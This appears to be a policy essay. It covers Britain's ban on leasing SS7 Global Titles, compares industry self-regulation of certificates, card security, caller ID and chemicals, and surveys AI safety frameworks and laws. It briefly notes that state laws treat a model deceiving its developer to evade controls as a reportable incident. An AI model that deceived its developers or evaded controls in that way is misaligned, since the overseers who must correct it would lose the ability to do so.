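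Ofcom also commissioned a study from Enea, which used data from its signalling firewalls around the world between January 2020 and February 2024. Enea linked thousands of +44 addresses to malicious signalling. On the company's own threat score, +44 ranked sixth among country codes, and no other G7 country was in the top ten. It ranked third on a broader count of suspicious messages, but that count includes harmless messages from badly configured equipment. In one case, several +44 addresses were among hundreds used to track a person in Latin America for about two years.

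Enea gave Ofcom 64 examples of British-coded addresses, or groups of addresses, associated with abuse. Ofcom compared them with what the operators had told it:

- Roughly 40% were leased from three of the eight operators that had admitted to leasing.
- Roughly 30% came from numbers held by four British operators that had said they did not lease.
- Roughly 25% came from numbers that nobody was entitled to use, because Ofcom had withdrawn them from their former holders, for example after a company went out of business.

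The second group suggests that asking operators about their own conduct has limits, even when the regulator has legal powers. Ofcom thought that these operators were either sending the malicious messages themselves or leasing addresses without saying so. The addresses may instead have been forged, which could also explain some of the unallocated numbers. Those numbers also raise the question of why the receiving networks accepted signalling from addresses that should not have existed.

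The percentages describe Enea's examples, not all abuse of British addresses. Enea could observe only networks that used its firewalls, which it has an interest in selling. But the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber security agency, had also found that a small number of +44 addresses seemed responsible for a disproportionate share of malicious traffic. It told Ofcom that attackers had used such addresses to track people and intercept login codes in Britain and abroad.

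The finding most damaging to self-regulation was that Enea's examples implicated all four of the largest lessors, including the one with the most thorough checks and technical controls. Some abusive queries use the same message types as the service the lessee has declared, so the lessor, like a network filtering messages about its customers abroad, has difficulty telling them from legitimate traffic.

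Ofcom described the problem as a market failure, because an operator that leases out an address is unlikely to suffer from what its lessee does with it. The operator earns rent from the lease, and competition gives it no reason to be careful.

### Why the Telecoms Security Act was not enough

Britain already had a tougher security law than most countries. The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 requires public telecoms providers to identify and reduce the risks to their networks, prepare for future ones, and limit the damage after a breach. Regulations made in 2022 add specific duties, and a government code of practice explains how larger providers can meet them.

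Under that code, operators should treat incoming signalling as untrusted, although SS7 was built on the assumption that it could be trusted. They should introduce the code's technical measures in four phases between March 2024 and March 2028. An operator may choose a different approach, but Ofcom can require it to explain why. The measures overlap considerably with the GSMA's filtering guidelines, but a regulator checks whether operators have acted on the code.

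Outgoing signalling gets far less attention. Under the code, operators remain responsible for what others do with numbers they lend out, but the code doesn't specify what controls they should apply. It also covers only providers with an annual turnover of at least £50 million, and some of the lessors appeared to be smaller. The law, written mainly to keep attacks out of British networks, therefore did little to stop attackers from using British addresses to target networks elsewhere.

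### The ban and the operators' objections

Ofcom had a more direct power through its control of British mobile numbers. It can fine companies that break its conditions for using the numbers, and take the numbers back. On 22 April 2025 it banned new leases with immediate effect and gave existing ones a year to end. It let two kinds of lease continue until 22 October 2026. These were technically harder to move away from, and Ofcom had no evidence of their misuse. Ornadel identified them as arrangements for virtual operators and connected devices. Ofcom's July 2024 proposal had set a single deadline of 1 January 2026.

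Ofcom also stopped companies from creating Global Titles out of numbers that another operator had passed on to them. It extended its existing rules on misused and unallocated numbers to any company that holds British numbers, even one that does not count as a communications provider. Operators may still share a Global Title within their own corporate group, or with a supplier that uses it only to serve them.

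The GSMA did not respond to the consultation. Two other industry bodies, the Mobile Ecosystem Forum and the Federation of Communication Services, supported the ban. Eric Priezkalns, who drafted the forum's response, later wrote in Commsrisk's *UK Sets Precedent for Other Countries by Banning Global Title Leasing* that not all forum members had liked his position.

BT and several other companies wanted Ofcom to use its existing powers or give the GSMA's code legal force. A binding code would have allowed legitimate leases to continue and fixed the code's main weakness, that compliance was optional. Ofcom replied that abuse had continued even where operators had good controls. Enforcement would also have been slow, because Ofcom would have had to show that someone had misused an address and that the operator had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Much of the evidence would have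 been on foreign networks. A ban is easier to enforce because the regulator only has to show that a lease exists.

Vodafone and Virgin Media O2 suggested allowing one level of leasing but no subletting, with Ofcom approving each lease and keeping a register. Ofcom answered that its evidence of misuse concerned the companies holding the leases, not those subletting from them, and that approving leases individually would be a poor use of its resources. It also refused Vodafone's request for a transition period when an operator sells a subsidiary, since the buyer could plan for the change before the sale.

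Other companies asked Ofcom to exempt their lines of business. BT argued that virtual operators would face extra costs and give their customers a worse service. Ofcom found that the vast majority of British virtual operators did not use leased addresses, and that the rest could move onto their host network's equipment. Cubic Telecom, which connects cars, said that the restricted use of its leased addresses made abuse unlikely. Ofcom replied that the company could obtain its own numbers or use another technique, Global Title modification.

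Jersey Airtel complained, more fairly, that smaller operators might struggle with the cost and expertise that strict rules required, and asked for lighter ones. Ofcom accepted that small companies could face a proportionately higher burden, but refused to lighten the rules because bad actors would exploit any exception. No company leasing out or renting a British address told Ofcom that the cost of switching to an alternative would be excessive, and some had begun to switch before the ban. This supports the GSMA's 2023 statement that most uses had alternatives, and makes it harder to explain why so few lessors had acted on the code.

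The Channel Islands operator Sure challenged the evidence. It argued that Enea might have counted messages from misconfigured equipment as attacks, and that one rogue company should not discredit every lessor. Ofcom conceded that some of Enea's measures included harmless traffic, but pointed to others that focused on malicious activity. It also agreed that many leases were legitimate. The case for the ban does not depend on most lessees being dishonest, because a single successful query may be enough to put someone in physical danger.

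3G Telecommunications, which runs a number-lookup service, predicted that abusers would move to better-hidden methods. Vodafone agreed that a ban alone would not stop them, but thought it would make it easier to tell whether an address was valid. It did not think evasion was a reason to avoid regulating. Ofcom replied that losing addresses that foreign networks trusted would still set abusers back, even if they could rent elsewhere.

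The weakest point in Ofcom's scheme is Global Title modification, which remains legal. A customer sends its messages to the operator, which replaces the customer's address with its own and passes them on. Ofcom acknowledged that the customer can still direct signalling from the operator's address, and encouraged companies to choose safer alternatives. But modification relies on the operator's controls, which was Ofcom's reason for refusing to permit leases routed through the operator's network. Under new guidance, operators should check modification customers carefully, and lookup services are also treated as a higher-risk business. Ornadel called the guidance on lookup services "pretty onerous" and pointed out that the GSMA runs such a service.

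### Jersey, Guernsey and the results so far

The ban does not apply in Jersey, Guernsey or the Isle of Man. Ofcom allocates +44 numbers to the islands' operators on behalf of their own regulators, but cannot enforce its rules there. This matters because the islands had been a major source of the abuse. Island operators also leased addresses for some of the uses that operators wanted to protect, such as security testing and bulk texts, while Ofcom knew of no British operator that did.

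In September 2024 Jersey's regulator told its operators that it was inclined to follow Ofcom, subject to the outcome of the British consultation. Guernsey's regulator proposed its own ban in January 2025. It too had commissioned Enea, which confirmed that a company Enea regarded as an attacker had used an address leased by a Guernsey operator.

The National Cyber Security Centre urged Britain's international partners to adopt similar restrictions. After Miller and Lange published their findings in April 2026, Commsrisk complained that other countries had not done so. Sweden's regulator, PTS, has called the use of Global Titles "often uncontrolled" and commissioned a report on the subject, according to Telecompaper's *Swedish watchdog PTS says use of Global Title address protocol can pose security risks*.

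The main British deadline passed on 22 April 2026, and the later deadline for the two excepted uses passed on 22 October 2026. Ofcom does not appear to have published a count of the leases that ended or a new measurement of malicious traffic from +44 addresses. The earlier figures would be a useful baseline if Enea repeated the study. A fall in abuse from British addresses would show that the ban had worked in a narrow sense, but researchers would also need to check whether the same companies had started using addresses with other country codes.

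Miller and Lange's work shows that leasing is only one of the ways tracking companies get access. Tango Networks UK, one of the networks that the tracking queries of November 2024 passed through, had told Ofcom that it supported the ban. Its appearance in the traffic does not mean that it took part, and the queries predate the ban, so the case is little evidence of whether the ban is working. But it is a reason to expect that a tracking company that loses a lease will look for a poorly supervised network that lets it in some other way.

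Telecompaper's *Ofcom fines telecoms provider over GBP 400,000 for number misuse* reports that Ofcom fined Tismi, a telecoms provider, £437,500 for leaving about 366,000 numbers exposed to scammers. The fine shows that Ofcom will punish operators for careless control of numbers, but the case concerned ordinary phone numbers. A fine over a Global Title would be a better test of enforcement, particularly if the operator had told Ofcom that it did not lease its Global Titles.

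Ornadel thought operators might regret failing to regulate themselves. He still defended the code because the task force had exposed how the leasing business worked and set sensible standards, which he suggested had perhaps helped Ofcom justify going further than a trade association could. There is some evidence for this, since Ofcom quoted the code's account of the risks at length and used its claim about alternatives to leasing in the case for a ban. The code failed to change operators' behaviour, but after it they could no longer credibly argue that leasing was safe or generally necessary.

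### The American ruling and its withdrawal

The United States also moved towards legal duties, but then turned back. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the FCC responded to the Salt Typhoon break-ins with a ruling on network security. It held that the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, a wiretapping law from 1994, already obliged carriers to protect their networks against unlawful access and interception. The FCC also proposed requiring them to certify every year that they had a plan for managing cyber risks. The ruling did not restrict the leasing of Global Titles.

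Its supporters argued that voluntary measures had failed to keep Chinese hackers out of the largest American networks. They wanted a duty that the FCC could enforce without waiting for Congress.

Trade associations, including CTIA, asked the FCC to reconsider. In November 2025, under a new chairman, Brendan Carr, the FCC voted two to one to withdraw the ruling and the proposal. The majority said the FCC had misread the 1994 law and that the ruling was unlawful and ineffective. They preferred targeted rules and cooperation with the carriers, which had agreed to steps such as installing security updates faster and tightening control over who could log in. Commissioner Anna Gomez dissented, saying the FCC was giving up enforceable standards in return for promises that would not stop state-backed hackers.

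The legal objection has some merit. The relevant section of the 1994 law requires carriers to ensure that interceptions on their premises happen only with lawful authority and the involvement of their own staff. Reading it as a general duty to secure the whole network is a considerable stretch, and a court might have rejected it. But that was a reason to find a firmer legal basis. The FCC also dropped the proposed certification, which would have given it regular information about what carriers were doing, so it had to rely on their own accounts, as it had when it reviewed their SS7 defences in 2018.

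Parliament had given Ofcom explicit security powers, and its control of numbers gave it a clear basis for the leasing ban, whereas the FCC was trying to derive a broad duty from an old statute. But federal law also gives the FCC authority over American telephone numbers, so it could probably have regulated the leasing of American Global Titles in much the same way. It had asked carriers about such leases in its 2024 inquiry, but neither the ruling nor its withdrawal settled what to do about them.

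## When other industry-written standards fixed known risks

No operator that leased out Global Titles signed the GSMA's code, and Britain eventually banned the practice. Companies in other industries have also written rules for known dangers, sometimes more successfully. Researchers or companies have measured at least part of the results for website certificates, payment cards, American caller ID and chemical plants.

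### Website certificates

A secure website presents a certificate, a file in which a company called an issuer vouches that the site's encryption key belongs to whoever controls the web address. The largest browser makers decide which issuers' certificates browsers accept. If an issuer checks applicants carelessly, a criminal can get a certificate for someone else's address and impersonate the site.

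A certificate that was correct when issued becomes riskier with age. The owner may sell the web address, or a former supplier may keep a copy of the key, and the old certificate still works until it expires. Issuers can cancel a certificate early, but browsers do not reliably find out. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) explains that checking for cancellations slows pages down or times out, and that issuers do not always cancel the certificates they should. Browsers reliably enforce expiry dates, so a shorter lifetime limits the harm from a bad certificate, whatever made it bad.

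The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of certificate issuers and browser makers, writes the rules. A change needs support from two-thirds of the issuers and a majority of the browser makers that vote. The first rules allowed certificates to last 60 months, with a planned cut to 39. The Forum's *Ballot 193* (2017) reduced the limit to 825 days. When issuers voted down a further cut in 2019, Apple announced that its Safari browser would reject new certificates valid for more than 398 days, and other browser makers followed.

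Apple later proposed reducing the limit in stages to 47 days, and the forum voted on the plan in April 2025. All four browser makers that voted and 25 issuers supported it, five issuers abstained, and no one opposed it. The issuers may have found the arguments convincing, but they also knew from experience that browser makers could act without them.

The limit on certificate lifetimes fell to 200 days on 15 March 2026 (Hicks, 2026, *47-Day Certificates*). It will drop to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029, according to Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming*. In *Certificates limited to 199-day expirations*, Stanford University IT warned the university's website managers that most major browsers already flagged sites that broke the limit as insecure, or soon would. Visitors see the warning, so nobody has to investigate a site owner who ignores the rule.

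Browser makers can also exclude an issuer altogether. In 2017 they began to withdraw trust from certificates issued by Symantec, then one of the largest issuers, and Symantec sold its certificate business. According to Ristić's *Entrust in Trouble* (2024), Entrust, another long-established issuer, had persistent technical problems from 2020 onwards, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, objected to how it handled them. In June 2024, Google announced in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) that Chrome would stop accepting new Entrust certificates. It cited six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve, documented in public incident reports.

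From 12 November 2024, Chrome showed a full-page warning on sites with newly issued Entrust certificates. Certificates issued earlier kept working until they expired, which gave Entrust's customers time to find another supplier.

These measures show that issuers and site owners follow the rules on lifetimes, but not how many impersonations the rules have prevented. The arrangement also gives a few large companies a lot of power. Google described its decision on Entrust as its own opinion, and an issuer that disagreed would have had little recourse. But the rules changed repeatedly to reduce a known risk, and companies that broke them lost business.

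### Payment cards

Businesses that handle card payments have to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Its twelve main requirements include encrypting card numbers sent over open networks, restricting who can see them and testing security regularly. The card companies set up a council to write the standard, but the council does not enforce it (PCI Security Standards Council, *Council CTO on Verizon's 2018 Payment Security Report*, 2018). The card companies enforce it through contracts with banks, which in turn bind the businesses whose payments they process.

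Verizon, which has a consulting arm that assesses compliance, used interim assessments for its *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024). These take place several months before the annual assessment that counts. Nearly all the organisations had passed an earlier annual assessment, so the interim results show whether they kept their defences in place afterwards.

| Year | Organisations meeting every requirement | Average share of required controls missing |
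|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

2023 was the worst of the nine years from 2015 by the first measure, but the third best by the second. An organisation fails the first measure if it misses a single control, so the 14.3% does not mean that most organisations had abandoned the standard. Verizon thought the work of moving to a new version, PCI DSS 4.0, had probably contributed to the fall. Its sample changes from year to year and may not be typical of all businesses that take cards. Verizon also sells help with compliance, so it benefits when compliance looks difficult.

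Earlier compliance rates were lower still. eWeek's *PCI DSS Compliance Is Low but Shows Improvement* (2014) reported that 11.1% of the companies Verizon assessed in 2013 were fully compliant, up 3.6 percentage points from 2012.

Compliance with the card standard varied widely by requirement. In 2023, 90.5% of organisations fully met the requirement to encrypt card data sent over open networks, but only 47.6% met the one on regular security testing. Encryption needs comparatively little attention once it is running, while testing takes repeated effort. Verizon described many organisations' approach to the standard as "fire and forget". Similarly, ENISA's survey found that far more European phone operators filtered signalling than tested their defences.

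Contracts have thus led businesses to install most of the required controls, though many let some lapse between annual assessments. The compliance figures do not measure how much card data thieves stole, so they cannot show how much the standard reduced the risk.

### Caller ID in the United States

Caller ID had a weakness much like SS7's. A dishonest caller could display someone else's number, and the receiving phone company could not check it. Engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force wrote STIR, a set of protocols for authenticating the number. ATIS, the North American industry body that also belongs to 3GPP, worked with the SIP Forum, another industry group, on SHAKEN, which specifies how to use STIR.

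The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) describes how the combined system, STIR/SHAKEN, works. The caller's phone company adds a digital signature and a grade of A, B or C to the call. The grade reflects how much the company knows about the caller and the caller's right to use the number. The receiving company checks the signature and can use the result when deciding whether to block the call or label it suspicious.

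Congress made the system compulsory in the TRACED Act of 2019, which required its "speedy implementation", as Trusty (2026) recalls in *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty*. The Act gave the FCC a much firmer legal basis than the wiretapping law it relied on for its 2025 ruling on network security. The industry still runs the certificate system that phone companies need to sign calls. STI-GA, the governing body, defends this arrangement in its *2025 STIGA Public Report* (2026), saying that industry can react quickly when circumstances change.

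Coverage is uneven. TNS, which supplies call-analysis services to phone companies, found that 85% of the voice traffic between seven of the largest American carriers in 2025 was signed and verified. Among smaller carriers, only 17.5% was, according to Haraburda's *What Telco Must Do Next on STIR/SHAKEN*.

The gap has technical and legal causes. STIR/SHAKEN works only on networks that carry calls using internet technology, and a single older link along the route strips out the signature, as the Cloud Communications Alliance's *Non-IP Networks and STIR/SHAKEN* explains. A small carrier may therefore sign a call that arrives unsigned. For older networks, the FCC required only "reasonable measures" towards a solution. It also gave carriers with no more than 100,000 lines extra time, until June 2023 (FCC, 2025), but shortened the extension by a year for those without their own network equipment,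 which it thought likely to be a source of illegal robocalls.

The FCC has been closing the gaps one at a time. In 2022 it extended the duty to companies that bring foreign calls into the country, and in 2023 to other intermediaries. TLP's *FCC Releases Adopted NPRM Proposing Measures to Close the Non-IP Caller ID* (2025) summarises a proposal to make carriers either upgrade their older networks or adopt another form of authentication within two years. In May 2026 the FCC was still proposing to repeal remaining extensions.

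A signature also depends on the honesty of the company that adds it. In comments to the FCC on how well the system worked, five organisations complained that companies were giving A grades to calls that did not deserve them, and eight blamed older links (TransNexus, *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy*). TNS (2026) warned in its half-year report that even calls with strong authentication could be fraudulent or unwanted. TCAPsec, the encryption standard for SS7, would have had the same limit.

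The FCC can exclude companies that break the rules by removing them from its Robocall Mitigation Database, because phone companies may accept calls only from companies listed there. STI-GA reported that many companies lost or gained authorisation to sign calls in 2025, following FCC enforcement and other orders.

The law brought signing to most calls between the largest carriers. But the share of signed calls does not show how much fraud has fallen, and the FCC still assumed in its 2026 proposals that illegal calls were a serious problem.

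### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

American chemical companies launched Responsible Care in October 1989, when the public had largely lost faith in them. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984. Trade associations have generally written environmental codes only for industries that the public and government distrust, according to Nash, who studied such codes.

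The Chemical Manufacturers Association required its members, about 180 companies that produced most of the industry's output, to adopt the programme. It had ten principles and more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Companies assessed their own progress each year and reported it to the association. The association could expel members for persistent violations, but it had not expelled any when *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examined the results.

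Andrew King and Michael Lenox, two business-school researchers, wanted to know whether members cleaned up faster than other companies. They used reports of toxic emissions that plants had to file with the government, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Their method had four steps:

1. They weighted each chemical by its danger, using the smallest spill that companies had to report to the authorities. This was one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much.
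2. They added up each plant's weighted emissions for each year.
3. They estimated what a plant of the same size in the same line of business would have emitted that year, and subtracted this from the actual figure. A positive result meant that the plant was dirtier than expected.
4. They averaged the results for each company's plants, giving larger plants more weight, and compared how fast members and non-members improved.

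Members were dirtier than expected at the start and improved more slowly than non-members. The industry's total weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. The industry improved faster after 1990, but the members' own rate of improvement hardly changed. King and Lenox suggested that the programme might have helped non-members more, perhaps because it drew public attention to them.

The evidence that membership made companies worse is weaker. When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That test relied on the few companies that joined or left during the study. The models also explained little of the variation in improvement. The safest conclusion is that the programme did not make members clean up faster.

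Later research on pollution was less favourable still. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. After accounting for companies choosing whether to join, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), the same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. A different statistical method gave only 0.66, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but both methods showed a reduction.

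Companies also benefited in ways unconnected with pollution. Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company did less damage to the others after the programme began. This supports the concern in Lenox (2004), *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, that companies may join for the protection and then make little effort. Lenox discusses two versions of the problem, that poor performers have the most to gain from joining and that a company may relax once it belongs.

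By 2002 the association had replaced the programme's old codes with a management system and introduced outside checks on security, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In 2005 it made independent certification compulsory for all members. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no discernible average effect on emissions.

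King was more hopeful about the changes. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he cites his newer work with Lenox and a colleague, which suggests that members had become more likely to use management systems that reduced toxic waste. This is consistent with the finding on certification, because the systems could have helped even if the outside checks added little.

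### Five conditions that may explain the differences

According to the Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, King has argued that the useful question is how and when self-regulation works. The table gives five possible conditions for success, drawn from these four cases and the signalling record. They are not an established theory.

| Condition | Website certificates | Payment cards | Caller ID | Responsible Care | Phone signalling |
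|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gatekeeper can exclude those who do not comply | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Rarely |
| Those who must pay for the fix suffer from the flaw and do not profit from it | Partly | Partly | Partly | For accidents, not pollution | Mostly no |
| Outsiders can see who complies | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| The fix helps its first adopter | Partly | Yes | Little | Partly | Filters yes, encryption no |
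| The insecure version has a date after which it is refused | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No |

Five chosen cases cannot prove this list of five conditions. Even if each condition were simply met or not met, there would be 32 possible combinations, and five cases can show at most five of them. The results are also hard to compare, because researchers measured emissions and accidents in one industry but only compliance in others. The cases can still show where a condition fails to predict the outcome.

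Browser makers and the chemical association differ most clearly in their power as gatekeepers. Chrome stopped trusting new certificates from Entrust, whereas a chemical company expelled from its association could have gone on making chemicals. King and Lenox similarly contrasted the chemical association with the American nuclear industry, whose own safety institute twice gave its assessments to the government regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. One scholar of the nuclear programme judged it highly successful.

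Payment cards show that having a gatekeeper is not enough. Card companies can exclude a shop, but they earn money from its sales and so have a reason to be patient. Google gave up much less when it excluded Entrust, since website owners could buy certificates from many other issuers. Phone operators are in a worse position, because blocking a foreign network leaves their own customers without service there. A gatekeeper may therefore need to be able to exclude a company without losing much itself. Some fixes have spread without a gatekeeper. European operators widely adopted home routing, although nobody could exclude them for not doing so.

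**Costs and benefits.** Responsible Care gives the strongest support for this condition. An explosion damages a company's own plant and injures its staff, while much of the harm from routine pollution falls on the neighbours. Members had fewer accidents but did not clean up faster, as one would expect if companies mainly fixed problems that cost them money. This is an inference, because the two economists' estimates do not test the explanation directly. Signalling fits the same pattern, since operators have done more to stop fraud against themselves than to stop spying on travellers.

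Certificates are a partial counterexample. Issuers had little to gain commercially from stricter rules and voted down shorter certificate lifetimes in 2019, but the browser makers prevailed. A strong gatekeeper can apparently make up for weak incentives. Payment cards suggest a different limit to incentives, because businesses suffer when thieves steal their customers' data but still let their defences lapse.

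Outsiders can check compliance with some standards more easily than with others. Anyone can read a certificate's expiry date, and Google could base its case against Entrust on public reports. But operators' customers cannot see which networks filter signalling, and the public sees only pooled results for the card standard. King and Lenox thought that self-regulation might need sanctions from "informed outsiders", who are independent of the industry but know enough to judge each company.

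The chemical industry shows why visibility may not be enough. The government published emissions data for both members and non-members of the industry's programme throughout King and Lenox's study, but members improved more slowly. Independent certification did not noticeably change emissions either, possibly because the programme concerned management practices and set no limits on pollution. Outside scrutiny matters less if it has no consequences or does not cover what causes harm.

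**Helping the first adopter.** Signalling filters protect an operator immediately, whereas TCAPsec was of little use until the operator's partners adopted it too. Authenticated caller ID had the same drawback as TCAPsec, because the first company to sign its calls gained little until others could carry and check the signatures. The law overcame this among the largest carriers, so a fix can spread even if it does not help its first adopter. An immediate benefit does not guarantee success either. A shop that protects its card data is safer whatever its competitors do, yet many shops still fall short of the card-security standard.

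The limits on certificates take effect on fixed dates, after which browsers warn visitors away from sites whose certificates exceed them. Britain also set dates for ending Global Title leases. The card council retired version 3.2.1 of its standard in March 2024, and Verizon reported that organisations had until 31 March 2025 to comply with its successor. The date changed the test that assessors apply, but a business that fell short could keep taking payments unless its bank or the card companies acted. The chemical association set no end date and told members to move at their own pace.

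The caller ID case suggests that a deadline has little effect unless someone rejects whatever doesn't comply after it passes. Small carriers had extra time, until June 2023, to start signing calls, but two years later few of the calls between them carried signatures. Other companies still connected unsigned calls, partly because a call could lose its signature in transit through no fault of the carrier that sent it.

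## Who writes AI safety and evaluation standards, and what makes them binding

In 2023, AI companies began publishing safety rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Industry bodies and governments have since added codes, standards and laws, many of which still depend on what the companies write for themselves. Most ask for evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. The main instruments in early December 2026 were:

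| Instrument | Author | What it requires | Legal force | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks, from 2023 | Each developer | Tests for chosen dangers, and stronger safeguards above a threshold | None alone, but some laws make developers follow them | The developer, sometimes with invited outsiders |
| Frontier Model Forum reports and information-sharing agreement | A body of large developers | Advice on testing; exchange of information about threats and flaws | None for the reports; a private agreement on sharing | No outside body |
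| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Governments and companies | A published framework, and limits on risk | None | No one formally |
| ISO/IEC 42001, 2023 | International standards committee | A management system for AI | Voluntary | Certification companies |
| MLCommons AILuminate, 2024 | Consortium of companies and academics | Nothing; it grades chatbots' answers to harmful requests | None | MLCommons |
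| SB 53, 2025 | California legislature | Large developers publish and follow a framework and report incidents | State law | State attorney general |
| RAISE Act, 2025 | New York legislature | Much the same | State law, from January 2027 | State officials |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | 13 appointed experts | Documentation, a copyright policy and, for the most advanced models, risk management | Voluntary way to comply with the AI Act | The EU's AI Office |
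| EU harmonised standards, first in 2026 | European standards committee | Detailed processes for "high-risk" AI | Voluntary, but following them counts as evidence of compliance | The company or a certifier, then public authorities |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Governments and companies | Disclosure of risks, means of shutdown, some outside testing | None | No one formally |

### Company frameworks and the Seoul commitments

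Anthropic published the first of these frameworks in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. For the risk that a model might help someone make a biological weapon, for example, a framework describes the level of ability at which the danger becomes serious, and the company tests whether the model has reached it. If it has, the company has to add safeguards, such as filters on the model's answers or better protection against theft, before it releases the model or, in some cases, trains it further.

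The company chooses which dangers to cover, sets the threshold, picks the tests and judges its own results. It can also rewrite the framework. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it would first check that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and would announce the change. This has some logic, because a company that holds back alone may lose customers without making anyone safer. But it also lets the least careful developer lead others to loosen their standards.

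At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from several countries, including Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, agreed to publish frameworks of this kind by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They promised to define when a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that threshold. Several signatories missed the deadline, and no one had the power to penalise them.

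The commitments still helped make safety frameworks normal. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on regulating frontier models by having developers adopt and publish these frameworks. That consensus formed even as the US government turned against state regulation and international meetings shifted to investment and adoption.

### Advice, certificates and grades

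The Frontier Model Forum is the closest AI equivalent to the GSMA. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It publishes technical reports on subjects like testing for biological risks and setting thresholds. Unlike the GSMA's filtering guidelines, these reports are public, but members do not have to follow them. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats, flaws in their models and worrying new capabilities. As with telecom operators' exchange of attack data, outsiders cannot tell how much the companies share.

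ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, applies to organisations that develop or use AI of any kind. It covers policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits. A certification company can check that the organisation has these and uses them, so a certificate is evidence of orderly management, but it does not show that a particular model is safe. In the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, such certificates did not noticeably reduce emissions.

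MLCommons, a consortium best known for tests of computing speed, instead tests what a model does. Its AILuminate benchmark, released in December 2024, contains thousands of requests across twelve kinds of harm, including violent crime, suicide and weapons. It grades a chatbot by how often it gives an unacceptable answer compared with reference models. MLCommons keeps some of the requests secret so that developers cannot simply train for the test. The grades are easy to compare between companies, but the benchmark covers ordinary misuse by chatbot users. It does little to test whether a model could carry out a cyberattack or escape its developer's control, which are among the dangers that frontier frameworks address.

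### Laws that hold companies to their own frameworks

Governments have used two main methods to give industry texts legal force. California and New York require developers to write their own rules and follow them.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a framework, follow it, and explain any significant change. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office, usually within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Its maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations.

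Both laws are milder than SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. While the newer bills were still before the legislatures, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that they had moved away from liability and towards transparency. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the state laws count a risk as catastrophic only if the deaths, injuries or damage would come from a single incident. A model that caused the same harm through many small incidents would seem to fall outside that definition. But the laws do count it as a safety incident when a model deceives its developer to evade controls.

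This method is attractive because officials do not have to know in advance what a good framework contains. They need only show that a company broke its own promise, which is easier than proving that it was careless. California thus has a public commitment it can enforce, which the FCC lacked when American phone carriers described their SS7 defences in 2018.

A company can comply with SB 53 by promising little in its safety framework, and a cautious lawyer may advise it to do so. The law reduces this danger by making developers explain how they use national standards, international standards and the industry's accepted best practices. A developer that ignored a widely accepted test would have to publish a framework that made the omission visible. But the law does not say which practices count as accepted, so bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum can influence what the public and the courts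 regard as normal. The fines are also small for the companies that must publish a framework, which have annual revenue above $500 million.

### Standards as evidence of compliance

The EU's AI Act of 2024 states general duties, and a committee turns them into detailed technical standards. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on harmonised standards explains that a company that follows them gains a "presumption of conformity" with the law. The authorities then have to prove that the product breaks the law.

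The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write these standards. Their joint committee, JTC 21, includes experts from industry, academia and civil society. Commission officials attend as observers, and the Commission reviews the finished text. The presumption applies only after the Commission lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal. This is a stronger check than any that SB 53 puts on a company's framework, because a public authority must accept the text before anyone can rely on it. But a mistake in an approved standard does more harm than one in a single company's framework, because the standard protects every company that follows it.

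The standards cover "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and are not specifically about frontier models. The Commission requested them in ten areas, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. It did not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, because that standard's goals and definitions did not match the quality management system that the AI Act requires.

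The work has taken much longer than planned. A presentation published by the Council of the EU lists an original deadline of April 2025, two years after the first request, and a revised deadline of August 2026. The high-risk rules were due to apply that month. Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, attributed the delay to the complexity of the subject, the standards bodies' limited resources, and the difficulty of reaching consensus in an unusually large and diverse committee. Parts of the AI Act also had no counterpart in existing international work.

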